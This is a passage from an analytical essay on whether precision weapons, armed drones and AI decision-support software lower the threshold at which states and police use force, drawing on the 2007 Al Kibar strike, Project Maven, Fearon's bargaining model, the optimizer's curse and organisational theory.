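# Does cheap, AI-assisted force change which problems institutions solve by force?

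## The question and the costs that hold force back

States and police forces can respond to a dangerous problem by negotiating, waiting, paying, imposing sanctions or using force, which ranges from a single arrest to a war. The threshold for force is how serious a problem must be, or how good a forceful option must look, before an institution uses force. New tools may shift that threshold. In recent decades armed forces have come to rely on precision weapons (guided weapons designed to hit a chosen point with little damage around it), then on armed drones, and lately on decision-support systems, software that sorts information and proposes targets or plans while a person formally decides. Critics fear that governments with these tools will bomb in situations they would once have negotiated over or tolerated. Defenders answer that better-informed force is used less often and does less damage.

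In 2007 the United States had to choose among most of these options at once. That April, Israeli officials showed the Bush administration photographs of a large building at Al Kibar, in the Syrian desert, that closely resembled the reactor that had made the plutonium for North Korea's first nuclear test. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. American intelligence chiefs had been badly wrong about Iraqi weapons five years earlier, so they gave the evidence to two fresh teams. Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence* tells the story from interviews with the officials. One team had orders to prove that the building was a reactor and the other to prove that it was something else. The second team's best alternative explanation was that the building was a fake reactor. But nobody found a plant for extracting bomb-grade plutonium, or any work on a weapon,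 and Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, reported high confidence in a reactor and low confidence in a weapons programme.

TradeArabia's *Bush 'considered attack on Syrian facility'* (2010) reports the reasoning in Bush's memoir. Bush thought that bombing a sovereign country without warning would bring "severe blowback". A covert team was unlikely to get in and out of Syria unseen, and the CIA drew up sabotage plans but thought they were unlikely to succeed. An attack also couldn't be put off indefinitely, because bombing a reactor already in operation can spread radioactive material. Bush chose to try diplomacy first. He would publish the intelligence, take it to the nuclear inspectors and the UN Security Council (which can impose sanctions), and keep the threat of force in reserve. Olmert called this strategy very disturbing. On 6 September, before Bush could try it, four Israeli jets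 destroyed the building.

The American and Israeli governments had seen the same photographs. The United States had many more bombers but declined to attack, so a lack of means cannot explain the difference. Israel was worried about a reactor in a hostile neighbouring country, and it weighed the consequences of an attack differently.

### What holds force back

Seven costs hold back a government or police chief considering a raid or a strike. The table lists what each kind of tool is supposed to do about them.

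| Cost | Precision weapons | Drones | AI analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own casualties | Crews can fire from further away | No crew aboard | No direct effect |
| Money | Fewer bombs for each target | Cheaper than raids or invasions | Fewer staff |
| Staff time for analysis | More, since each bomb needs an exact point | More, since someone must watch the video | Much less |
| Civilian deaths | Better aim, smaller blast | Long observation before firing | Better identification, faster estimates of harm |
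| Legal review | No direct effect | No direct effect | Quicker paperwork, though the legal duty stays with people |
| Domestic politics | Fewer shocking mistakes | No coffins, little public attention | No direct effect |
| Retaliation | A smaller strike may provoke less | A smaller strike may provoke less | Forecasts of how the opponent will respond |

The fullest official case for drone strikes is a speech by Barack Obama, which the White House published as *President Obama Speaks on the U.S. Counterterrorism Strategy* (2013). Obama said the previous decade of war had killed nearly 7,000 Americans and cost well over a trillion dollars. Raids could end in firefights with local tribes, he said, and the one that killed Osama bin Laden had badly damaged relations with Pakistan. He added that ordinary air power was less precise and that invasions killed civilians in large numbers. He argued that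 drone strikes were the least likely of these options to kill innocent people. But he also warned that their precision and secrecy could shield a government from the scrutiny that a troop deployment invites, and could lead a president to see drones as "a cure-all for terrorism".

The row for staff time shows why AI now matters so much. Precise weapons and drones made analysts' time scarcer, and AI is aimed at that shortage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch, and that some of it was never reviewed.

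Retaliation is the hardest consequence of force to judge in advance. Before Al Kibar was bombed, the CIA's analysts expected Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to answer an American strike with all-out war. He did not go to war after the Israeli strike, and Ynetnews quotes Hayden admitting that the analysts were wrong. Assad might have reacted differently to a strike by American stealth bombers. A better forecast of his response would have made bombing look less risky, whereas good information about the weapons programme counted against it.

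### How a target is made

In an alliance such as NATO, politicians decide on military intervention before the formal targeting process begins. Ekelhof, who spoke with more than fifty military practitioners, describes that process in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) as a cycle of six phases that overlap and feed back into one another. For a reader outside the military, it can be simplified to five jobs: collecting information, identifying a target, checking it, matching it to a weapon and approving the strike.

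Collecting means pulling together satellite images, drone video, intercepted calls and documents. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led the Pentagon's Project Maven, says in the CSIS guide that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering the data. At this stage, AI labels vehicles and buildings in images, translates messages and puts everything on one map.

Analysts identify targets by studying a whole system, such as air defences or fuel supply, to find the parts whose loss would matter. Ekelhof reports that this can take many months and should ideally start in peacetime. NATO members find it politically awkward to study countries they are at peace with in this way, so a force may enter a war with few prepared targets and run out within days or weeks. Software that flags unusual activity, or scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, shortens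 this work.

If preparing a target list took days instead of months, a government could keep one ready for a country it is only quarrelling with. This is one way faster analysis could affect the decision to go to war as well as the fighting. It is an inference from how the process works, and it needs testing.

Staff first check whether the intelligence is still right, then whether the target is lawful, whether it serves the commander's aims, and what would happen if they left it alone. Speed harms this checking most. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional case by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, follows an analyst who has three minutes to review a man's risk score. The analyst cannot read the man's dialect, skips part of the evidence and confirms the score. A fictional case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows where a check can become a formality.

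Matching means choosing the weapon and estimating the harm to people nearby. Software has helped with both for years. The law of war then requires a commander to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Dorsey (2025) warns in *Proportionality under Pressure* that AI tools may reduce this judgement to a calculation, for example by treating a preset number of acceptable civilian deaths as the answer. Legal review would then take less effort because less of it would be done.

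The commander decides whether to accept, reject or suspend a target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led American forces in the 2026 war in Iran, said that humans would always make the final decision while AI turned hours, and sometimes days, of work into seconds. A report on military AI from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, opens with that remark and recalls an army demonstration in which 20 people using Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, did what had taken 2,000 in 2003. But witnesses who testified to Congress in September doubted that human approval guarantees control once AI has cut the time for stepping in (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

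### Two ways for AI to enter a decision for war

Most writing on military AI is about choosing targets in a war that has already begun. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe two ways AI could affect the earlier decision to go to war.

Automated self-defence is the route to war with no person involved at the crucial moment. A state authorises a machine to respond to an attack, and the response itself amounts to going to war. The examples given are underwater drones that clash and escalate, and automatic replies to cyber attacks. The careful sequence of targeting jobs does not apply because self-defence leaves no time for it.

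Cheap analysis mostly reaches leaders through decision-support software, which supplies predictions or recommendations but leaves the final judgment to people. Such software can generate, evaluate and rank courses of action, as *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes, so it can affect which options a leader sees and how each one looks.

Erskine and Miller identify four likely "complications". Machines lack human forbearance and can misread signals such as a warning shot, so a clash may escalate by accident. People may defer to the software's output (automation bias) and lose their own skill at judging. A state that relied on opaque software may be unable to explain why it went to war. The organisation also changes around the software, perhaps becoming less responsive to criticism from abroad. Deference and organisational change affect the threshold for force most directly, while the problem of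 explanation arises mainly after the decision.

They call the direct use of AI in these decisions inevitable, though speculative for now. They base the claim of inevitability on the spread of AI in medicine, courts and aviation, rivalry between states, and technology companies' new military contracts. This is decent evidence that leaders will have the software, but much weaker evidence of what they will do with it.

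### Starting, and how much

The decision to start is the choice to use force on a problem at all, and the volume of force is the number of strikes, raids or arrests that follow. Israel's decision to start at Al Kibar led to a single raid. In Iran in 2026, Maven helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the CSIS guide. The United States had already chosen war by then, so the figure doesn't show whether the prospect of such speed made that choice easier.

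A tool can substitute for a more violent one, or it can add force where an institution would otherwise have used none. A stun gun, for example, substitutes when a police officer fires it instead of a pistol, and adds force when the officer fires it at someone they would otherwise have kept talking to.

Drones can replace deadlier raids and also lead a government to use force where it otherwise would not. Suppose a government is watching ten hideouts and would normally raid two of them, killing ten people each time. It buys drones, whose strikes kill three people each. If it strikes only the same two hideouts, deaths fall from 20 to 6. If it strikes those two and five others, deaths rise to 21, even though each strike kills fewer people than a raid. Obama's comparison of drone strikes with raids and invasions is sound for the first two hideouts but doesn't apply to the other five, where the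 government would have used no force.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that cheap force lowers the threshold for using force. Cheap AI analysis in particular would do so by adding forceful options and making them look cheaper and cleaner. McCauley's *Promise or peril?* (2026) argues that AI decision support could alter calculations about violence and the thresholds of warfare. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, lists the same worry among the reasons people wary of military power may distrust military AI. Governments share the worry to some extent, and a 2024 declaration supported by 61 states includes a lower threshold for conflict among the risks of military AI.

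The hypothesis would be supported if an institution got a new tool and then used force on problems it used to handle by talking or waiting, while the problems and the rules stayed the same. More strikes in a war already under way would not count as evidence. Experiments come closest to meeting these conditions, because a researcher can give two groups the same crisis and offer only one of them the cheap option.

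One rival view is that better information prevents force, because it exposes false alarms and bad plans and may steady the people in charge. The philosopher Karina Vold, whose work Erskine and Miller summarise, thinks decision support could sharpen commanders' reasoning and offset their fatigue. If this view is right, officials should shelve strikes after seeing the analysis, and do so more often as the analysis improves. Al Kibar looks like such a case, since Bush told Olmert that an attack needed a finding of a weapons programme. But Zenko adds that Bush's main concern remained the danger to American interests of another pre-emptive attack on a Muslim country. Bush may have used the intelligence more to explain his decision to Olmert than to reach it.

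Another view is that cheap force deters. Opponents who expect a quick and accurate strike give way or avoid provoking one, so the weapon stays unused. If so, opponents who know about the capability should change their behavior before anyone fires, for example by provoking less or settling faster. A fall in strikes alone would not show deterrence, since the targets may be in hiding or already dead.

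The last rival explanation is that political rules matter more than tools. In 2013 Obama announced that, outside the Afghan war zone, the United States would strike only people who posed a continuing and imminent threat, would capture them where it could, and would fire only with near-certainty that no civilian would be hurt. The aircraft did not change with the policy. If this explanation is right, strikes should rise and fall when leaders rewrite the rules, and barely move when a new tool arrives under existing rules.

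These explanations can all be partly true, and they are hard to separate because governments disclose some of their strikes but hardly any of the strikes they decided against. Bush's decision not to bomb Al Kibar is public knowledge largely because he and Hayden wrote memoirs and their colleagues gave interviews. A count of strikes leaves out the problems that officials considered bombing but left alone, and finding the threshold for force requires comparing those problems with the ones they bombed.

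## What cheaper force and cheaper analysis should do in theory

In the simplest theory, a government uses force when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. The expected benefit is the chance of success multiplied by the value of solving the problem. Suppose a raid has a 60 percent chance of success and would cost 20, counting lives, money and political trouble on one scale. The raid is justified only if solving the problem is worth more than about 33, since 60 percent of 33 is about 20. If a drone has the same chance of success at a cost of 4, solving the problem need only be worth about 7, so force is now also justified for problems worth between 7 and 33.

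Analysis changes the chance of success. If staff find a better plan, the chance may rise to 90 percent, and at a cost of 20 the threshold drops to 22. But they may also discover that the chance was never more than 30 percent, which puts the threshold at 67. By this rule, cheaper weapons always make force more attractive, while better analysis can make it more or less attractive. The rule simplifies real decisions, in which a government may count only its own costs, its opponent may offer a deal, and its estimates may be wrong.

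### Who bears the cost

In *The Moral Hazard of Drones*, a 2012 New York Times essay, the philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps applied to drones the idea that people take greater risks when others bear the consequences. Drones spare the attacker's own troops, so few voters object, and foreign civilian deaths mount slowly enough for the news media to overlook. Kaag and Kreps compare this with Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who used a ring of invisibility to kill a king at no risk to himself, though the ease of the killing did not justify it.

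The most telling evidence is a legal argument by the Obama administration. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 limits how long a president can keep American forces in hostilities without congressional approval. Asked why continued strikes didn't violate it, the administration replied that they involved no American ground troops and exposed Americans to no serious risk. By keeping its own forces safe, the attacker had avoided a political check as well as casualties. Sterbenz and Trager, in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, count 568 American drone strikes between 2002 and 2015 with no pilots lost.

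A government's more frequent use of a cheaper weapon isn't by itself a moral hazard. Suppose attacking a target would bring a benefit of 5, but a raid would involve losses of 6 for the government, so it does nothing. A drone strike would reduce the government's losses to 1, but people living near the target would suffer harm of 6. A government that counts only its own losses will strike, although the total of 7 exceeds the benefit. If the harm to the neighbours were only 2, the total would be 3, and a government that counted everyone's losses would also strike. Whether cheaper force creates a moral hazard therefore depends on how much harm others suffer and how heavily the people in charge weigh it.

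Defenders of drones argue that small covert strikes kill far fewer civilians than other weapons and avoid the costs and risks of a larger war, according to Nextgov's *Can we wage a just drone war?* (2012). Like Obama's comparison of strikes with raids and invasions, this argument doesn't cover places where the alternative was no force at all. David Cortright, a scholar of peace movements, made this point in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012). He had no objection to keeping soldiers safe, but worried that the availability of drones would weaken the moral and political restraints on using force in the first place. Daniel Brunstetter, a political scientist at UC Irvine, fears that drones will weaken the rule that war should be a last resort, and thinks they are becoming a default.

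A better objection to the moral hazard argument is that precision can make killing civilians more politically damaging. Shane (2012), in *The Moral Case for Drones*, quotes Henry Crumpton, a former CIA counterterrorism official, who thinks that technological change has made the public less tolerant of the routine slaughter of earlier wars, such as the firebombing of Dresden. If he is right, leaders give more weight to foreign deaths as weapons improve, because they bear some of the political consequences. But this requires the public to learn of the deaths, and drone campaigns are often secret.

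Kaag and Kreps also doubt that more choice leads strategists to better decisions. In an essay quoted by Foreign Policy in Focus, they argue that precise weapons may make officials careless about whom they target, because the weapon is exact while terms such as "enemy combatant" are vague. They compare this to a skilled dentist painlessly removing the wrong tooth.

### Why cheap war need not mean more war

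Opponents can negotiate, and both sides suffer losses in war, but the simple rule treats the opponent as a passive target. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two rational governments would ever fight when they could agree on the likely result beforehand and avoid the losses.

His model has two states, A and B, dividing a prize worth 1, such as a disputed territory. If they fight, the winner takes everything. Suppose A would win 60 percent of the time and a war costs each side 0.10. War is then worth 0.50 to A (0.60 minus 0.10) and 0.30 to B (0.40 minus 0.10). Any split that gives A between 0.50 and 0.70 leaves both better off than fighting. This is the bargaining range, and its width is the sum of the two sides' costs. If war costs each side only 0.02, the range shrinks to between 0.58 and 0.62.

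Cheap war alone does not cause war in this model, because there is still a narrow range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. For example, if A gets 0.60 and B gets 0.40, both do better than the 0.58 and 0.38 they would expect from war.

Cheaper force can change who gets what. Suppose drones cut A's cost of fighting to 0.02 while B's stays at 0.10, so both sides prefer a settlement to war if A's share is between 0.58 and 0.70. If A holds 0.55, it was content before and would now rather fight. But B would concede up to 0.70 to avoid a war, so A may gain a larger share without using force, and a count of strikes would show no effect.

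Costs in the model are relative to the value of the prize. A war that costs 20 costs little compared with a prize worth 1,000, but more than a prize worth 10. Cheaper force should therefore matter most in small disputes, where threats used to lack credibility because everyone knew the issue wasn't worth a fight.

For war to break out, something must stop the two sides from finding or keeping a deal. Fearon thinks two obstacles matter most. (A third, a prize that nobody can divide, he finds less convincing, since states can usually add money or concessions elsewhere.)

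One obstacle is private information. Suppose A has a 60 percent chance of winning but doesn't know what a war would cost B. A makes a single demand, and B accepts it or fights. A larger demand gains A more if B accepts, but B will go to war over it if its costs are low. In the figures below, which illustrate Fearon's framework but are not his, every cost within the stated range is equally likely.

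| A's cost of war | What A knows about B's cost | A's best demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Between 0 and 0.20 | 0.65 | 25% |
| 0.02 | Between 0 and 0.20 | 0.69 | 45% |
| 0.02 | Between 0 and 0.04 | 0.61 | 25% |
| 0.02 | Between 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.665 | 15% |

When force becomes cheap for A alone, A gambles more and the risk of war nearly doubles. When it becomes cheaper for both sides in the same proportion, the risk doesn't change. If A's cheap force comes with better information about B, as in the last row, the risk can fall below its starting level. The worrying case is a state with drones facing an opponent that has none and that it understands badly. AI could make force cheaper and intelligence better at the same time, and the model doesn't show which effect is larger. The useful information is how much B would endure, which is much harder to learn from satellite photographs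 than the location of B's tanks.

B could announce its costs, but a B with high costs gains by claiming low ones, so A has reason to ignore the announcement. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan and made no real compromises. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately, and Japanese intelligence knew Russia's weaknesses in the region well. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't correct the Russian view because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army and because explaining the war plan would have spoiled it.

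Military AI may have the same problem. Lindsay (2024) points out in *The More Dismal Science* that many plans for using it depend on speed, stealth and surprise. A state that reveals such a capability to frighten an opponent helps the opponent counter it. If AI makes a state stronger without making its strength visible, deterrence is more likely to fail.

The other obstacle is commitment. A state that is growing stronger may promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to the promise, so its rival may prefer to fight now rather than accept worse terms later. In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks when the expected shift in power is large enough compared with its cost of war, so when force is cheaper, a smaller shift is enough. The Israeli raid on Al Kibar fits this pattern, since a Syrian bomb would have permanently changed the terms between the two countries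 and a single air raid was a cheap way to prevent it.

Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several such commitment problems. A sudden lead in AI might be such a shift, and it could also create more things worth fighting over. Lindsay mentions Taiwan, whose chip factories may make the island matter more to the United States.

### Whether cheap threats work

Traditional theories of deterrence hold that threats convince people when making them requires a sacrifice or a risk. The strategist Thomas Schelling's example was an army that burns the bridge behind it so the enemy knows the army can't retreat. During the Cold War the United States kept thousands of troops in Germany who couldn't have stopped a Soviet invasion. Moscow knew that their deaths would draw America into the war.

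By this logic, drones make poor threats because they risk nothing. Zegart (2014) argues in *Deterrence in the Drone Age* that they make good ones because a government can keep up drone strikes for years. An expensive threat shows that a government is willing to start fighting but not that it will continue, and voters tire of wars that kill their own soldiers. She puts the price of a Reaper drone at about $12 million, compared with ten times as much for an F-22 fighter and $2.1 million a year to keep one American service member in Afghanistan. If opponents believe that the strikes will never stop, they may give in early.

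She limits the claim in later work that draws on a survey of foreign military officers. *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated*, from Stanford News, reports that the claim applies when states with next-generation drones, which could operate against air defences, confront states without them. She also expects opponents to develop countermeasures.

Lindsay objects that a target can't tell whether its enemy is using machines because they are the most effective weapon available or because the enemy is unwilling to lose anyone. A target that suspects its enemy is unwilling to take losses has a reason to test this by killing civilians. This is consistent with research Lindsay cites on Pakistan, where militants under drone attack carried out more terrorist attacks on civilians.

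Gartzke (2019) argues in *Blood and robots* that fighting normally ends disputes partly by teaching each side how strong the other is and how much it will suffer for its cause. A battle between machines shows whose machines are better, but little about how much either side is willing to suffer. He expects conflict to become more frequent and less decisive as costs fall, and the temptation to attack civilians to grow.

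To work, a threat must also come with a promise to stop if the target complies. The Atlantic Council (2021) quotes an article by Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto, who conclude that armed drones are poor tools of coercion against terrorists. Constant surveillance and low-risk killing do harm a terrorist group, but they make it hard to communicate a clear threat or to reassure members that they will be safe if they comply, and members who expect to die either way have no reason to give in.

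Zegart's argument seems strongest for a limited threat, such as continuing to bomb a government's air bases until it signs an agreement. A drone threat is much weaker evidence that the attacker would send troops if the bombing failed. Opponents who can endure the strikes may therefore hold out. The likely result is a long campaign that was easy to begin and has no obvious stopping point.

### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

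Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that AI will make people more important in war. They made the case more briefly in a Brookings Institution paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). A decision needs data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a building is a reactor, and judgement means deciding what each outcome is worth. Cheaper prediction increases the demand for judgement, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

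They expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and goals clear, as in logistics, and people to keep the advantage where data are poor and goals disputed, as in strategy and command. They consider automation dangerous when the goal is clear but the data are bad, for example when software picks the wrong target. If they are right, AI should change how much force governments use more than whether they go to war, because going to war is about as hard a judgement as a government makes and there are few past cases to learn from.

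A commander who can say in advance what should happen in each case can make one judgement and apply it many times. For example, they might set a rule that every target above a certain risk score is approved. The number of strikes can then grow without anyone weighing each one.

The main weakness in the argument is that a rising need for judgement doesn't produce more of it. A commander with two hours to review options can spend 12 minutes on each of ten, but little more than a minute on each of a hundred. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that clear judgement may be missing in war. They also foresee so many people having a say in each decision that nobody dares to act. The first problem would lower the threshold for force and the second would raise it.

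Their division of labour has also become less clear since 2020, when they described AI as a tool for statistical prediction. Software that ranks whole plans needs weights for deaths, money and political risk, so whoever sets those weights has made part of the judgement before the leader sees the list.

### The best-looking option of many

An extra option may hurt a government, although by the simple rule it never can, because the government is free to ignore it. Kaag and Kreps had one reason for doubting the rule, and estimation error is another. Every estimate contains some error, and the option that looks best is often the one that has been most overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Similarly, a firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the work.

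*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that the option with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate on average. Call that option the winner, and suppose another option is really the best. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, and the winner's true value is no higher than the best option's true value. The winner must therefore fall short of its estimate by at least as much as the best option does. If the estimates are unbiased, the best option matches its estimate on average, so the winner falls short on average, unless the choice is certain to be right.

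Smith and Winkler's basic case has three options, all truly worth 0, and estimates with a typical error (standard deviation) of 1. On average, the highest of the three estimates overstates its option's value by 0.85. The overstatement shrinks when the options' true values differ. It is 0.54 when they lie 1 apart and 0.07 when they lie 3 apart, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced their original figures of 0.22 and 0.00.

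Andrew Gelman, a statistician, stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes people too optimistic about the option they choose, though the choice itself may be sound. That is reassuring for a commander who has to choose one of several targets, but less so for a government that could also leave the problem alone, because an inflated estimate can make a bad option look better than doing nothing.

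To see how much the number of options matters, suppose that every forceful option would leave a government worse off by 1 and doing nothing is worth 0, so the right decision is always to do nothing. Its staff estimate the value of each option with independent errors. The table shows how often at least one option looks better than doing nothing.

| Number of options | Typical error of 1 | Typical error of 0.5 |
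|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 90% |

With ten options and an error of 1, the best-looking one appears on average to be worth about 0.5 more than doing nothing, although it is really worth 1 less. If the staff still consider ten options, better analysis that halves the error cuts the chance that force wrongly looks better than doing nothing from 82 to 21 percent. But if they use the time they save to produce a hundred options, the chance rises to 90 percent.

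In this example, halving the error offsets a list of options seven and a half times as long. The army demonstration of Maven, which cut the staff needed a hundredfold, suggests that output can grow by much more than that. But it measured wartime targeting work, and nobody has published a comparable figure for generating options to start a war. Large gains in accuracy would still outweigh such growth. With an error of 0.25, a hundred options would produce a false case for force only 0.3 percent of the time.

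The example assumes that no forceful option is any good. In a real crisis some may be, and a longer list makes the staff more likely to find one. The mix of options also matters. Suppose software produces 100 strike plans and 3 proposals for negotiation, all equally good. If the errors in rating them are independent and of similar size, a strike plan will rank first 97 percent of the time. A planning staff could remove this tilt by asking for as many diplomatic options as military ones.

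The errors in real plans are seldom independent. If every plan rests on the mistaken belief that the opponent won't retaliate, for example, all of them look better than they are. Smith and Winkler found that shared errors weaken the curse. If half of the variation in the errors is common to all ten options in the table, the chance that at least one looks worthwhile falls from 82 to about 54 percent. If the errors are identical, the chance is 16 percent, the same as for a single option. But when the shared belief is wrong, every plan makes force look worthwhile, and a leader may take their agreement for confirmation.

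The obvious remedy is to check the winning option again. If a separate team estimates only the best-looking of the ten options, using different evidence and with the same typical error, a bad option passes both checks 13 percent of the time. If the staff submit the next option on the list after each failure, the figure rises to 23 percent. The second estimate has to be independent, because a team that uses the same images and software will mostly repeat the first answer. Bush's two rival teams on Al Kibar were this kind of check, though both had to work from American and Israeli intelligence.

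Planners can also discount every estimate in advance. If they know that options like these are worth about −1 on average, and that their true values vary around that average by as much as the estimates err, they should move each estimate halfway towards −1. They would then value an option that seems worth 0.5 at −0.25 and reject it. This removes the bias on average, provided the planners are right about how such options usually turn out. A military staff would need to record what earlier plans were expected to achieve and what they achieved. Few governments have started enough wars under similar conditions to make the average meaningful, but an air force that strikes every week could collect enough results.

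### A disarming first strike

The most serious version of the hypothesis concerns nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence depends on the expectation that the victim of any attack will have enough surviving weapons to retaliate. States therefore hide weapons on mobile trucks and submarines. If AI could find them by combining satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and sonar, a government might believe that it could destroy a rival's whole arsenal before any of it could be launched.

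Fearon's model shows why this would be dangerous. He compares the problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot.

Suppose A would win 63 percent of the time if it attacked first and 57 percent if it waited for B to attack. If war costs each side 10 percent of what is at stake, any split that gives A between 53 and 67 percent is stable. If war costs each side 2 percent, A will attack unless it has at least 61 percent, and B will attack unless A has at most 59 percent. No split is then stable, even though the advantage of striking first has not changed.

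Nuclear war would normally harm the attacker far more than any prize could justify, so a modest advantage from going first doesn't make attacking worthwhile. A successful disarming strike would be an exception because it would prevent retaliation, and with it most of the harm to the attacker. The decision to strike therefore depends on how many of the defender's weapons the attacker expects to survive.

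That estimate has to be extremely accurate. If an opponent has 100 nuclear weapons in separate places and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, ten survive on average. At 99 percent, one survives on average, and the chance of destroying all of them is 37 percent. At 99.9 percent, that chance rises to about 90 percent, which still leaves about one chance in ten that a surviving weapon could destroy a city. These figures assume that failures are independent, but a decoy that fools the software once may fool it everywhere. Al Kibar was an easier target because it was a single building that couldn't move.

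*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner 2026) gives reasons to doubt that AI can do this. The data a state would need are often missing or corrupted, and an opponent's own AI systems can produce false signals. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever opponent to change any problem that AI has learned to solve, in this case perhaps by adding decoys or missiles or by changing routes. The attacker also can't rehearse the whole attack against the real target, so it would have no record of how well its predictions had worked.

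The example of 1914 is also somewhat reassuring. Fearon writes that European leaders then had extreme views about the advantage of striking first, yet had lived in peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thinks such an advantage mostly makes other causes of war worse, by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept. He also notes that technology making both total victory and total defeat more likely can discourage war, because governments that care most about survival won't take the risk.

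These arguments are strong reasons to expect a disarming strike to fail, but weaker reasons to think a government would expect it to fail. Officials who compare many attack plans will tend to favor one whose chances have been overestimated, and a second team checking the plan would probably have to rely on the same satellites and sensors as the first. A leader who feared an imminent attack might also accept odds that would look insane in peacetime.

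A state that thinks a rival's AI can find its missiles may put them on higher alert, scatter them during a crisis or let local officers launch them if they lose contact with the capital. Each of these steps makes an accidental launch more likely, even if the rival's software doesn't work. The rival would have trouble reassuring the state, because it would have to reveal what its sensors can and can't see. That would help the state hide its missiles.

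## How available tools come to define an organisation's problems

Before anyone can weigh the costs and benefits of different responses to a problem, somebody has to define the problem and list the responses. Suppose armed smugglers bring fuel and weapons across a border every week. Customs officers see lost taxes, a development ministry sees villages with no other income, and the army sees an insurgency's supply line. A raid is the obvious remedy only if the army's view prevails. A new tool could lead to more use of force by helping that view prevail, even if it changed nobody's estimate of what a raid would cost.

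In 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan named a simple form of this idea the "law of the instrument": a small boy with a hammer finds that everything needs hammering. The psychologist Abraham Maslow wrote the better-known version, about nails, two years later. Maslow was describing someone who has only a hammer, but governments have many tools. The United States, for example, did not bomb the reactor at Al Kibar after learning of it. Research on organisations explains more precisely how a tool can shape a problem.

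### Plans that are ready before the problem

*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes "organised anarchies", whose members disagree about goals or discover them along the way, don't fully understand how the organisation's methods work, and take part in decisions only intermittently. Universities are the main example, but the model is meant to describe part of what any organisation does.

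Problems, solutions, participants and choice opportunities flow through such an organisation more or less independently. Problems are whatever worries people inside or outside it. Solutions are products that their makers want others to use. A computer, in the paper's phrase, is "an answer actively looking for a question", meaning that people who have one look for work it could do. Participants have limited time, so anyone in one meeting is missing another. Choice opportunities are occasions when people expect the organisation to make a decision, such as a budget round or a weekly security meeting. Each occasion is a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time, and the decision depends on the mix.

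In the smuggling case, suppose a border guard's death makes the news and ministers meet on Thursday. The air force brings a strike plan it drew up two months ago against another group on the same road. The foreign ministry would like to talk to the smugglers' clan elders, but the ambassador who knows them is abroad and the talks would take three weeks to arrange. The ministers want to announce something that evening, so they approve the strike, although no one has compared it with the talks. The minutes now describe the smugglers as terrorists.

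Madeleine Albright reasoned from the available tool in much the same way in 1993, when she argued for American intervention in Bosnia. McCallion (2025), in *Grand Strategy*, recalls her asking Colin Powell, the country's top general, what the point was of having "this superb military that you're always talking about" if the United States couldn't use it. But there was no major bombing campaign in Bosnia until 1995, so ready forces and a determined advocate were not enough to bring one about sooner.

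Cohen and colleagues also built a computer simulation in which ten people faced ten decisions and twenty problems under 324 sets of conditions. On average they made nine of the ten decisions but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. They often decided before anyone had raised a problem, or after the problems had moved to another decision. In organisations with a hierarchy, 86 percent of the important decisions that came up early were made in one of these two ways.

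The simulation leaves out the part of the theory that matters most for force, which is the matching of particular solutions to particular problems. It represents all solutions by a single number, 0.6, which scales how much people's effort achieves. Faster analysis would raise that number, which would have much the same effect as a lighter workload. Under a light load, 55 percent of decisions solved problems, compared with 36 percent under a heavy one. So if AI only speeds up the work, the simulation suggests that governments would solve more of their problems. If surveillance software also finds many more suspicious trucks and villages, the load rises again.

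The case for expecting more force therefore rests on the verbal theory. With planning software, the air force could bring a new plan to every meeting, rather than an old plan to some of them. Officers can have a strike plan ready by morning, while negotiations still have to wait for the other side to respond. Software can also draft peace terms or a sanctions list overnight, so force would gain the least advantage over options that need nobody else's agreement.

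### Routines and the leader's menu

A government relies on its organisations to detect most problems and work out possible responses. Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* compares their routines to a football team's plays. Eleven players can't each do what seems best at the moment, so they rehearse set moves and the quarterback calls one. A president likewise chooses mostly among actions that large organisations have already practised.

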